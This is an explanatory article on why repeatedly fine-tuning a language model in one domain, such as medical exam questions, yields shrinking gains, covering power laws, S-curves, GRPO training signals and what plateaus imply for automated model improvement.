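# Diminishing returns from repeatedly fine-tuning one model in one specialist domain, and what they mean for growth from automated model improvement

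## What is repeated fine-tuning, and when has it saturated?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. Developers use it to fit a general model to a specialist field such as medicine, and they often repeat it, testing the model and improving the training data before each new round. The first round usually brings a large gain and later rounds bring less. These diminishing returns matter to a hospital or company deciding whether to pay for another round. They also matter for forecasts of AI progress, because AI systems have begun to run this kind of training themselves.

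A fine-tuning run starts from an existing model, called the base model. Suppose a developer wants a model that answers multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which make up a widely used test called MedQA. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions with worked answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable.

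In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own to each question instead of copying answers it is given. A verifier, which can be an answer key, a program, a person or another model, decides which are right, and training makes those more probable. For medical calculations the rule can be very simple, as in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025), where the model earns a reward of 1 when its final number is within 1 percent of the correct value.

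In the common versions of this method, the model learns from differences among its answers to the same question, so a question it always gets right or always gets wrong contributes almost nothing. The medical training pipeline in *InfiMed2* (2026) therefore prioritizes questions that the model, after supervised fine-tuning, answers correctly in three to five of eight attempts.

### Rounds and epochs

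An epoch is one pass over the same training data. A round is one cycle of preparing the data, training the model and testing it, and it usually contains several epochs. *InfiMed2* used five epochs in its supervised stage and three in its reinforcement learning.

An older experiment shows why the two need separate names. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on factual questions that it could answer only some of the time. Its test accuracy rose from 29.93 percent to a peak of 32.98 percent in a run of ten epochs. Runs of 15, 20 and 25 epochs peaked within 0.02 points of that figure. Accuracy at the end of the run fell from 32.74 percent after ten epochs to 30.50 percent after 25, because the model overfitted the training examples and did worse on new questions. The team then retested the model on the whole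 pool of training questions and trained it again on those it now half knew, mixed with some it knew well. This second round raised the peak to 33.80 percent. Further rounds reached 33.79 percent, and Li and colleagues suspect that the pool held no new information by then.

A model has saturated on a task when further rounds of the same kind of fine-tuning improve its performance little or not at all. Li and colleagues' model met this definition after its second round. The plateau between ten and twenty-five epochs is weaker evidence of saturation. It shows only that the model had learned what it could from one fixed set of examples, and training on a new selection from the same pool still helped.

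Rounds also differ in where training starts. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used both common arrangements on MedQA. In each round, the current model writes ten solutions per question, and the team marks them against the answer key. In the supervised arrangement, the team starts each round from the base model and trains it on the correct solutions plus 1,000 worked examples, because training the latest model further would overfit. Only the data carries over from round to round. In the other arrangement, the team continues training the latest model on pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same question, which shifts the model towards the right one.

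When each round retrains the base model, a rise in scores has to come from the new data, but when each round continues from the last model, it may also come from the extra training. Continuing can also cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training, which can build up over rounds. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics with an older method for comparison, it scored 52.63 percent on MedQA after one continuing round and 41.32 percent after three. With their own way of choosing solutions, the score stayed at about 53.5 percent, so forgetting isn't inevitable.

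### Measuring what a round adds

The marginal gain is the improvement that one further round adds to the result of the round before. The obvious unit is the percentage point. A second measure is the share of the remaining error that the round removes, where remaining error means the share of test questions the model still gets wrong. If $s_t$ is the score in percent after round $t$, that share is

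$$\frac{s_t - s_{t-1}}{100 - s_{t-1}}.$$

The two measures can disagree, as a pair of invented models shows.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: score | 60% | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Points gained | | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Share of remaining error removed | | 37.5% | 28% | 17% |
| Model B: score | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Points gained | | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of remaining error removed | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

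Model A starts with 40 percent of the questions wrong. The first round fixes 15 of those 40 points, the second fixes 7 of the remaining 25, and the third fixes 3 of the remaining 18. Its returns diminish both in points gained and in the share of remaining errors removed. Model B also gains fewer points each round, but only because fewer errors are left to fix. Every round removes half of them, so its returns don't diminish when measured by the share of errors removed.

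The right measure depends on how the model is used. If every correct answer is worth the same, points are the right unit and B is slowing down like A. If the model has to complete a long chain of steps without a mistake, the error rate matters more. A model that errs on a share $e$ of its steps, independently each time, takes $1/e$ steps on average to make its first mistake. For B, that number doubles each round, from 2.5 to 5, 10 and 20, while for A it rises from 2.5 to 4, 5.6 and 6.7. A curve that looks nearly flat near the top of a chart can therefore still represent a large practical gain on long tasks.

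Late gains are also easy to confuse with noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 85 percent has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If A's second and third rounds were scored on separate samples of that size, the 3-point difference between them would just miss the usual 95 percent threshold for significance. Scoring both rounds on the same questions narrows the uncertainty. Smaller tests are much noisier. Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why*, an account of reinforcement-learning runs on one or a few processors, that results on 36 test samples changed order when the test grew to 500.

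A third measure divides the gain by the money, computing power or time used to achieve it, which the first two ignore. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report enough in *BroRL* to calculate this. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and continued training it in two ways on the same hardware. One run kept the old setting of 16 answers per question. Its mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.08 in 56 hours, about 0.7 points per hundred hours, and then slipped slightly over the next 78. The other run used 512 answers per question, which brought the gains back, but they shrank from about 0.9 points per hundred hours over the first 123 hours to about 0.35 over the last 51. That run finished at 63.03.

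### Why a curve goes flat

It is worth checking that the training was working before calling a model saturated. Verma's troubleshooting guide starts with such checks. For example, if the reward stays at zero, the program that extracts the model's final answer may be broken.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that learn when to act and when to abstain, includes such a check. In the original runs, about 15 of every 16 groups of answers gave no training signal because every answer in the group received the same reward. The researchers made the sampling more random, doubled the answers per group from 8 to 16, and trained for 250 iterations instead of 150. The share of groups with no signal fell to about 3 in 16. Performance on unseen cases stayed in the same range, so a lack of training signal is unlikely to explain the plateau. When a plateau persists after this kind of check, the remaining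 possible causes are the test, the training method and the base model.

**The test has little room left.** Suppose 12 percent of the questions in model A's test have wrong or ambiguous answer keys, so that even a flawless doctor could expect to score only about 88 percent. A then gained 15 of the 28 points still available, then 7 of 13, then 3 of 6, or roughly half each time. The decline in the share of errors A removed each time would come entirely from the test, and A would be improving as steadily as B.

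Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are similar but well below that level, they call the test stagnated, since it may still separate better models. Nearly half of the 60 tests they examined showed saturation. Similar scores among unrelated models are therefore one possible sign that a test has saturated, and specialists can check whether the remaining wrong answers are due to faulty questions. The most direct evidence comes from a harder test in the same field, or one with fewer errors. If the same rounds of fine-tuning still produce gains there, the old test was hiding the model's improvement.

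**The training method is exhausted.** In this case, the same base model improves again on the same test once the developer changes the data, the reward or the procedure. One example is the model that resumed its gains with 512 answers per question.

A curve that *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits to training runs makes the idea more exact. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes it, the score after an amount of computing $C$ is

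$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $r_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the computing at which half the total gain has arrived, and $B$ a measure of how efficiently the run uses its computing. The ceiling and the speed are separate quantities. One recipe can rise quickly and level off below another that started slowly, so a plateau under one recipe doesn't fix the ceiling for the next.

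Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, for rounds in which a model trains on its own correct answers. A better model gets more answers right, which gives it more data for the next round and keeps the improvement going for a while. But the performance the theory guarantees stays below a limit that is under 100 percent and rises with the number of questions in each round. Actual scores may exceed this limit, since it applies only to guaranteed performance.

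More data of the same kind can also make a model worse. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 factual examples did up to 14 percent worse than models fine-tuned on 240. Resetting many of the most-changed parameters to their old values improved performance, in some cases by more than 10 percent. Those models evidently still had the knowledge, but fine-tuning had made them worse at using it.

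**The base model can learn no more.** In this case, different methods all stop at about the same score, while a stronger base model scores higher with the same recipe. *EvoCoT* (2025) tests several base models with one recipe, in which a model writes out the reasoning that leads to known answers and then trains on it, for up to three rounds. One small model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 over two rounds and gained nothing in the third. Llama3.1-8B improved slightly in the first round and declined after that. Size can also matter. The survey describes a larger model that needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match and then pass one with 8 billion parameters.

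This is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can try every method. The Llama result is ambiguous. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't write good enough reasoning to learn from. If so, training it on a stronger model's solutions might have improved it.

Zhong and colleagues' work allows that comparison. Their seven-billion-parameter model scored 68.74 percent on MedQA after three supervised rounds, with most of its gain coming from the first. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 96.0 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *science and medicine*, so a model of this size still had plenty of room to improve on the test, even if the best models had little. The same base model reached 73.99 percent when it trained on solutions written by a stronger model, so it could also have learned more. The main limit was the method, which relied on the model's own solutions.

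### From one task to many

The evidence so far concerns one model on one task, but arguments about growth concern systems that improve models. Such systems also seem to make their largest gains at the start. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading language models 24 hours per run to improve a smaller AI agent by retraining it and rewriting the software around it. In successful runs, the first version the language models tested typically supplied about three quarters of the total gain.

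That alone doesn't determine what happens to overall progress. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work, if enough work happens in parallel and builds on earlier results. Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to achieve, because AI progress would have to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-assisted progress may come as a temporary "growth spurt" if the parts that AI improves fastest are already close to their ceilings. For example, a program that runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. This leaves open whether a system that improves models can keep producing gains if each task it works on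 levels off.

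## How fast do the gains shrink from round to round?

Outside medicine, researchers who publish a score for every round usually find that most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds, with little or none by the fourth. How quickly the gains shrink varies widely, and in some experiments a later round adds more than the first.

Developers have repeatedly trained language models on the models' own answers since at least 2022, when STaR appeared. In STaR and the later ReST-EM, each round uses the model's correct solutions, as in the supervised arrangement described earlier. Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, from 2024, uses pairs of better and worse answers instead. When Zhong and colleagues ran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds on medical questions, performance improved at first and then declined with both methods.

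### Scores after each round

Recent experiments differ mainly in where the data for the next round comes from. Li and colleagues drew the data for every round from the same pool of about 169,000 factual questions. *CITING* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2023) used a stronger model as a teacher. Before each round, GPT-3.5 rewrote the student model's latest answers to 1,000 instructions, and the student learned to turn its own answers into the rewritten ones. GPT-4 then compared the student's new answers with those from the round before.

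In other experiments, the model supplies its own data. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In each round, the model writes several new versions of each proof and learns from pairs of better and worse versions, using Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a model to judge answers about images. The model learns only from synthetic pairs of answers that pass a filter.

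Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Write, Execute, Refine*, trained a small model to write instructions for a larger AI agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent stays the same throughout. A program checks whether each task succeeded. If the agent succeeds once and fails once with the same instructions, both attempts go into the data for the next round, so that the small model can learn what the instructions lacked.

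| Experiment and model | Data | What changed between rounds | Start | After each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | Factual questions | New selection of half-known facts from the same pool | 29.93% | 32.98%, 33.80%, then 33.79% after further rounds |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Factual questions | As above | 31.55% | 39.16%, 39.59% |
| Feng and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | New rewrites of the latest answers | – | Lead over the previous version, in points: 64, 24, 19, 10 |
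| *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, 11 billion parameters | Synthetic pairs of answers about images | New pairs, filtered with the latest judge | – | Gain of about 10% in round 1, then about 3% a round up to round 4 |
| *ImProver 2*, 7 billion parameters | Lean proofs | New versions by the latest model, mixed with older ones | 0.236 | Score for shortening proofs: 0.265, 0.318, 0.330, 0.299 |
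| Peng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Tool-use tasks | New instructions by the latest model, with the agent's attempts | 66.61% | 69.35%, 71.29%, 76.63% |
| Peng and colleagues, **no training between rounds** | Tool-use tasks | The trained model revised the written instructions | 67.28% | 70.67%, 76.63%, 75.33% |

In Li and colleagues' experiment, gains shrank much faster for Llama 3 than for Qwen2. Qwen2 gained 3.05 points in the first round and 0.82 in the second, about a quarter as much. Llama 3 gained 7.61 points and then 0.43, about 6 percent as much. The team also counted the facts in the training pool that Qwen2 answered correctly every time. That count rose by about 15,500 in the first round and 3,700 in the second, also about a quarter as much. Because the gains on both measures shrank by about the same factor, noise in the test probably doesn't explain Qwen2's smaller second gain.

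Feng and colleagues' figures need more careful reading, because each new version is compared with the one before it. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons that the new version won minus the share it lost, judged on the clarity of answers to general-knowledge questions. A steady lead would have meant steady progress. The fourth version was still slightly better than the third, winning 44 percent of its comparisons, losing 34 percent and tying the rest. On reading comprehension, however, the fourth round made answers less clear and less complete, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. GPT-4 was the only judge, and it rated clarity, depth and breadth, none of which directly measures correctness.

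In *ImProver 2*, the score for shortening proofs rose most in the second round. It gained 0.029, 0.053 and 0.012 in the first three rounds, then lost 0.031 in the fourth. Of two other measures of proof structure, one peaked after the third round and the other after the second. Before any training, the researchers gave the model extra information about each proof, such as the definitions it relies on. That alone raised the shortening score from 0.118 to 0.236, more than all the later training added.

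A shortage of examples can't fully explain why the image judge's progress slowed. As the judge improved, the share of synthetic pairs that passed the filter rose from 19 to 43 percent. Later rounds therefore had more data than the first, but each improved the judge only about a third as much.

Peng and colleagues' three training rounds added 2.74, 1.94 and 5.34 points, so the largest gain came last, contrary to the usual pattern. But the test had only 150 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The order of the gains could easily be chance, though the total gain of 10 points is fairly convincing. The last row of the table comes from a different experiment, in which the small model, already fully trained, revised the text of the instructions up to three times. Its weights did not change between those scores, so they don't measure how quickly fine-tuning saturates.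 Both rows include 76.63 percent because both report the score of the fully trained model after two revisions.

Gains level off in a similar way when models revise their answers without training. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), three OpenAI models worked on mathematics problems for 50 iterations, learning from feedback on their earlier attempts with no change to their weights. On problems from AIME 25, a mathematics competition, they gained an average of 16.7 percent over the first 20 iterations and 2.2 percent over the next 30. On a second set of problems, the gains were 21.2 and 3.5 percent.

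Published curves can also look better than a typical run, because researchers tend to continue with their best models. *Self-WSP* (2026) compares selected runs with ordinary ones in an experiment where a model improves itself by editing its own weights directly instead of training on examples. The researchers started four runs from each of three promising models and followed the best three of the 12, which kept improving. They had also named one run per starting model in advance, to see what an ordinary run looks like. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, one of the runs named in advance gained three points over eight further rounds, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4 to 23.4 percent.

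Selection also affects the fine-tuning results. *ImProver 2* reports the best round separately for each measure, and Li and colleagues report the peak accuracy within each round. A developer who has to choose a stopping point before seeing the test scores should expect somewhat lower scores.

### When more examples make a model worse

Each new round usually changes the examples and adds training time. Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of examples. They fine-tuned separate copies of five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to answer factual questions from memory, mostly about places. They trained the copies of each model on sets of 60 to 1,920 examples, and on all the examples they had. They sorted the training facts into five groups by how often the base model already got them right, and repeated the experiments with different random samples.

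In every group, accuracy rose between 60 and 240 training examples, peaked there, and then tended to fall. Models trained on all the available data had nearly the lowest accuracy. The size of the drop depended heavily on which facts the models were trained on. When Llama-3-8B trained on facts it had never got right, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered its accuracy by 8.86 points.

The study's headline drop of about 14 points seems to combine two changes: the number of facts and how well the model already knew them. The reported numbers fit a comparison between 240 facts the model already knew fairly well and 1,920 it didn't know at all. With facts from the better-known group alone, the same numbers imply a drop of only about 1.6 points between 240 and 1,920 examples, so the choice of facts mattered more than the number of them.

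The peak is also weak evidence about repeated rounds. Every copy started from its base model and went through its examples once, so no model had a second round. The test questions were also about facts outside the training set, and learning which country one town is in doesn't teach a model where another town is. The examples may mainly have taught the models how to answer this type of question, and a few hundred could be enough for that.

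A second reported peak has a similar weakness. In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to find themes in interview transcripts and got the best results with about 300 examples. They made the examples by paraphrasing ten themes 30 times each, so extra examples gave the model new wordings but no new themes. Neither 240 nor 300 is a general optimum, since in translation more data keeps helping well into the millions of examples.

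### The power law for data

The translation result comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarization, using up to 20 million examples. For a given base model, a power law described the results well:

$$L(D) = \frac{a}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the reference text, and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. The first term, $a/D^{\beta}$, is the reducible loss. The constant $a$ sets its scale, and the exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly it falls as $D$ grows. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however many examples of this kind the developer adds.

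For translation from English to German, with all of the model's parameters open to training, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.15. Doubling the data then multiplies the reducible loss by

$$2^{-0.15} \approx 0.90,$$

which removes about 10 percent of it. To halve the reducible loss, a developer needs to multiply the data by a factor $m$ for which $m^{-0.15} = 1/2$. This gives

$$m = 2^{1/0.15} \approx 100.$$

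A developer with 10,000 examples would need about a million. Halving the reducible loss again would take about 100 million.

For the model with one billion parameters, the fitted constants imply that going from 100,000 examples to 4.5 million cuts the reducible loss from roughly 0.45 to 0.25. The irreducible loss stays at 0.75, so 45 times as much data lowers the total loss by only about a sixth, from about 1.20 to 1.00.

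The same law predicts that gains shrink from round to round if each round adds the same number of new examples. The second round doubles the total and removes 10 percent of the remaining reducible loss. The third increases the total by half and removes 6 percent. The fourth removes 4 percent, and the tenth less than 2. To remove 10 percent every time, the developer would have to double the total each round, and by the tenth round the total would be 512 times the data used in the first.

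Examples count towards $D$ only if they are new. The method in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), where a model writes its own practice problems, therefore generates a new set for each round and removes any that duplicate earlier ones. Li and colleagues' third round used the same pool as the first two, so the power law gives no reason to expect a large gain from it.

The exponent varies with the task and the method. For summarization, Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 0.087, which means doubling the data removes only 6 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes nearly 3,000 times the data. Exponents were lower for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. On English-to-German translation, LoRA's exponent was 0.081, about half that of full fine-tuning.

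A larger base model helped much more than extra data. The constant $a$ falls as the model grows. In the English-to-German experiments with full fine-tuning, doubling the number of parameters removed about 30 percent of the reducible loss. Halving that loss would take less than four times as many parameters, or 100 times as many examples.

These results come from separate runs on data sets of different sizes, so applying them to successive rounds is an extrapolation. A round that continues from the last model may also cause forgetting, which the formula leaves out. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better output. In most of the experiments, lower loss went closely with higher-quality generated text, but among fully fine-tuned English-to-German models of different sizes, the correlation between loss and quality was only −0.18, where −1 would be a perfect match.

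### The S-curve for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers often keep the same questions and spend more computing power on them, so a law about the number of examples doesn't fit the situation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* instead relates the score to computing power, with the S-shaped curve introduced earlier. Rearranged to show how much of the possible gain is still missing, the curve is

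$$\frac{A - r_C}{A - r_0} = \frac{1}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}.$$

As before, $r_C$ is the score after an amount of computing $C$, $r_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the halfway point. A larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

In one comparison, the researchers' preferred recipe had a $B$ of about 2. At that value, a run has made 50 percent of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80 percent at twice that amount of computing, 94 percent at four times and 98.5 percent at eight times.

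The researchers preferred this curve to a power law because it gave more stable fits. It also suits a score such as the share of correct answers, which can't exceed 100 percent. They left out the earliest part of each run because including it made the fits less stable. In their longest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip) and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely.

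That is good evidence for the shape of the curve within one run, but the ceiling depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised one recipe's estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

### Exponential approach to a limit

A third curve comes from a theory of self-training in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025). The theory starts from the observation that a model usually does better when it writes several answers and picks the best than when it gives just one. Training on the picked answers improves its single answers, so the advantage from picking shrinks and the model has less left to learn from.

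Suppose the speed of improvement is proportional to the part of this advantage that training can still use up. If half of that part is gone, progress is half as fast. A quantity that declines in proportion to what is left of it follows an exponential curve:

$$U(t) = U_{\infty} + (U_0 - U_{\infty})\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Sun and colleagues apply this to the model's uncertainty, $U$, which is high when the model assigns low probability to its own answers. Uncertainty starts at $U_0$ and approaches $U_{\infty}$ as the number of self-training cycles, $t$, increases. Each cycle removes the same share, $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, of the remaining distance to $U_{\infty}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of decline and $e$ is about 2.718.

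For a small base model with one billion parameters, the fitted rate was 0.244. At that rate, each cycle removes about 22 percent of the remaining distance, so half of the original distance is gone after just under three cycles and about 91 percent after ten. The invented model B from the previous section, which halved its remaining errors every round, follows the same kind of curve at a faster rate.

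Sun and colleagues fitted the exponential curve to ten cycles of self-training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The curve explained more than 90 percent of the variation in uncertainty on two sets of mathematics problems. The team measured uncertainty on the training problems, so the fit doesn't show that performance on new problems follows the same path. It also doesn't show that accuracy follows the curve, because a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Accuracy on the training problems did improve, for instance from 30 to 45 percent on the harder set.

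### Why three or four rounds cannot identify the curve

The three curves make very different predictions about the long run. None of them ever reaches its limit, but the exponential curve and the S-curve each have a characteristic scale, measured in rounds for the exponential curve and in amount of computing for the S-curve. Once training has gone several times beyond that scale, almost nothing is left to gain.

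A power law has no such scale. With an exponent of 0.15, the twentieth doubling of the data removes 10 percent of the remaining reducible loss, just as the first did. The gains shrink and require more data, but they never effectively stop. The S-curve also behaves like a power law far beyond its midpoint, with $B$ as its exponent. If $B$ is 2, each further doubling removes about three quarters of the remaining gap, so the curve soon looks flat.

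A few early scores rarely reveal which of these a developer is looking at. Take an invented model that starts at 60 percent and scores 70, 75 and 77.5 percent after three rounds, each with the same amount of new data and computing. All three curves can pass exactly through those scores:

| Curve | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 70% | 75% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 80% |
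| S-curve | 70% | 75% | 77.5% | 78.9% | 81.7% | 83% |
| Power law | 70% | 75% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 98% |

For the power law, the loss in the table is the share of wrong answers. Each curve has three adjustable constants, enough to match three scores perfectly, so a close fit to three rounds is no evidence for any of the curves. Depending on the curve, the developer could conclude that the model is within 3 points of its limit or that it could still eliminate about nine tenths of its errors.

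A fourth round hardly helps distinguish the exponential curve from the power law, because their predictions for it differ by less than 0.4 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 79 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even if the first three scores were exact, the test would need around 50,000 questions for that difference to be twice the standard error. By the tenth round the predictions are more than 3 points apart, but few published experiments continue that long.

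Several of the scores above fell in the last round. None of the three curves can go down, so fitting one to the earlier gains would not have predicted the fall. The amount of data and computing also often changes from round to round, as it did for the image judge, so the round number is a poor measure of how much training a model has had.

Runs with many more measurements can still be ambiguous. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve for reinforcement learning with a simpler formula,

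$$R(C) = R_0 + b \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

in which $R$ is the score, $C$ the amount of computing, $C_{\text{ref}}$ a chosen reference amount, $R_0$ the score at that amount, and $b$ the gain for each unit of the logarithm. Under this formula, every doubling of computing adds the same number of points. It has no ceiling at all and would eventually predict scores above 100 percent, so it can hold only over a limited range.

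Both formulas still explained over 99 percent of the variation on average. The S-curve usually flattens only late in training, after most projects with limited computing power have stopped. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the amount of computing used to fit the curve, and predictions for coding and planning were less accurate. A developer can therefore use such a curve to decide on the next round, but it is much less useful for predicting where improvement will end.

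*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* comes closer to locating a ceiling because it has far more data than a few rounds provide. The researchers scored each run every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out questions, with 16 answers to each, and their longest run lasted 7,400 steps. Even so, based on three repetitions of the same recipe, they put the margin of error on the estimated ceiling at about plus or minus 2 percentage points.

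## Why does each round add less, and what restores the gains?

Experiments point to five reasons why each round adds less, and several can affect the same model at once. Early rounds bring out abilities the model already had, while later rounds have to teach it new ones. Useful examples also run out, the model can no longer distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, its answers become less varied, and new training undoes some of the earlier training.

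### The first round brings out abilities the model already had

A model can work out the right answer and still be marked wrong. Many tests require the final answer in a particular form, such as between two tags, and the marking program rejects anything else. A little fine-tuning teaches the model to use the tags, so its score jumps even though it has learned nothing about the subject.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how much of an early gain comes from learning the answer format. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics. Their strict score required the right answer and the right tags, while their lenient score ignored the tags. A short run raised the strict score from 5.0 to 17.5 percent and the share of solutions with the right tags from 9 to 53 percent, but the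 lenient score changed much less.

The team also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that people can often interpret. Training had mainly strengthened features linked to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. About 86 percent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. The researchers then added these features to the base model without training it, and its strict score rose to 19.2 percent, about what training had achieved.

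Longer training did improve the model's mathematics, but slowly. Over 2,000 more steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The strict score also ended at 40.8 percent, so the model was no longer losing marks for the form of its answers, and only better mathematics could raise the score further.

Self-training can produce the same early jump. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models on answers that the models themselves had generated and judged correct. Two of the models improved more in the first round than the quality of the chosen answers could explain. The researchers attributed the extra improvement to the format of the answers, because a lenient marking program found more correct answers than a strict one before the round, but not afterwards.

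Once these gains are used up, a model needs material that contains something new to it. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern at a much larger scale, in pretraining, where a three-billion-parameter model was trained on eight trillion tokens (short pieces of text). General knowledge stopped improving within the first trillion tokens, while programming and science kept improving until about the fourth trillion and then slowed. Raising the share of code and scientific text made programming and science improve faster again. A second increase, near six trillion tokens, did little, but switching to worked questions and answers helped much more.

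In a later comparison, the team continued training with different shares of this question-and-answer data. Between 84 and 419 billion further tokens, the average score rose only from 46.80 to 46.94 with a 30 percent share, but from 48.17 to 49.84 with a 70 percent share. Most of the 70 percent share's advantage was in programming and science.

Part of that advantage could again come from the question format, because the tests also consist of questions. A comparison by Qin and colleagues of two other developers' models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, makes this plausible. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.2 points higher than Qwen-2.5-3B when the test only checked which of the offered answers a model assigned the highest probability. Qwen scored 2.9 points higher when the models had to write out their answers. Qin and colleagues attribute the reversal to practice with questions and answers during pretraining.

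### Useful examples run out

In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, each answer in a group of answers to the same question earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

$$a_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

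Suppose six of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and no answer has any advantage, because the model has either no mistakes to avoid or no right answers to imitate.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often this happens. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, independently each time, a group of $G$ answers is all right with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group teaches nothing is therefore

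$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight answers and a success rate of 50 percent, the chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is $0.5^8 + 0.5^8$, or about 0.8 percent. At a success rate of 95 percent, it is about 66 percent.

| Success rate on the question | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 16 | Groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost none |
| 80% | 16.8% | 2.8% | almost none |
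| 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | almost none |
| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% |

The training signal therefore shrinks as the model masters the training questions. When the model gets a question right 50 percent of the time, it learns from almost every group of eight attempts. At 95 percent, it learns from one group in three, and at 99 percent from one in 13. The formula is symmetrical, so the model learns as rarely from a question it gets right 5 percent of the time as from one it gets right 95 percent of the time.

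Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44 percent of groups of eight attempts would teach the model nothing, compared with 17 percent of groups of 64. They also simulated a training run with 6,000 questions, in which the share of useless groups rose towards 100 percent. The simulation gave each question a separate success rate, so learning one could not help with another. In a real model, progress on easier questions may bring harder ones within reach and slow that rise.

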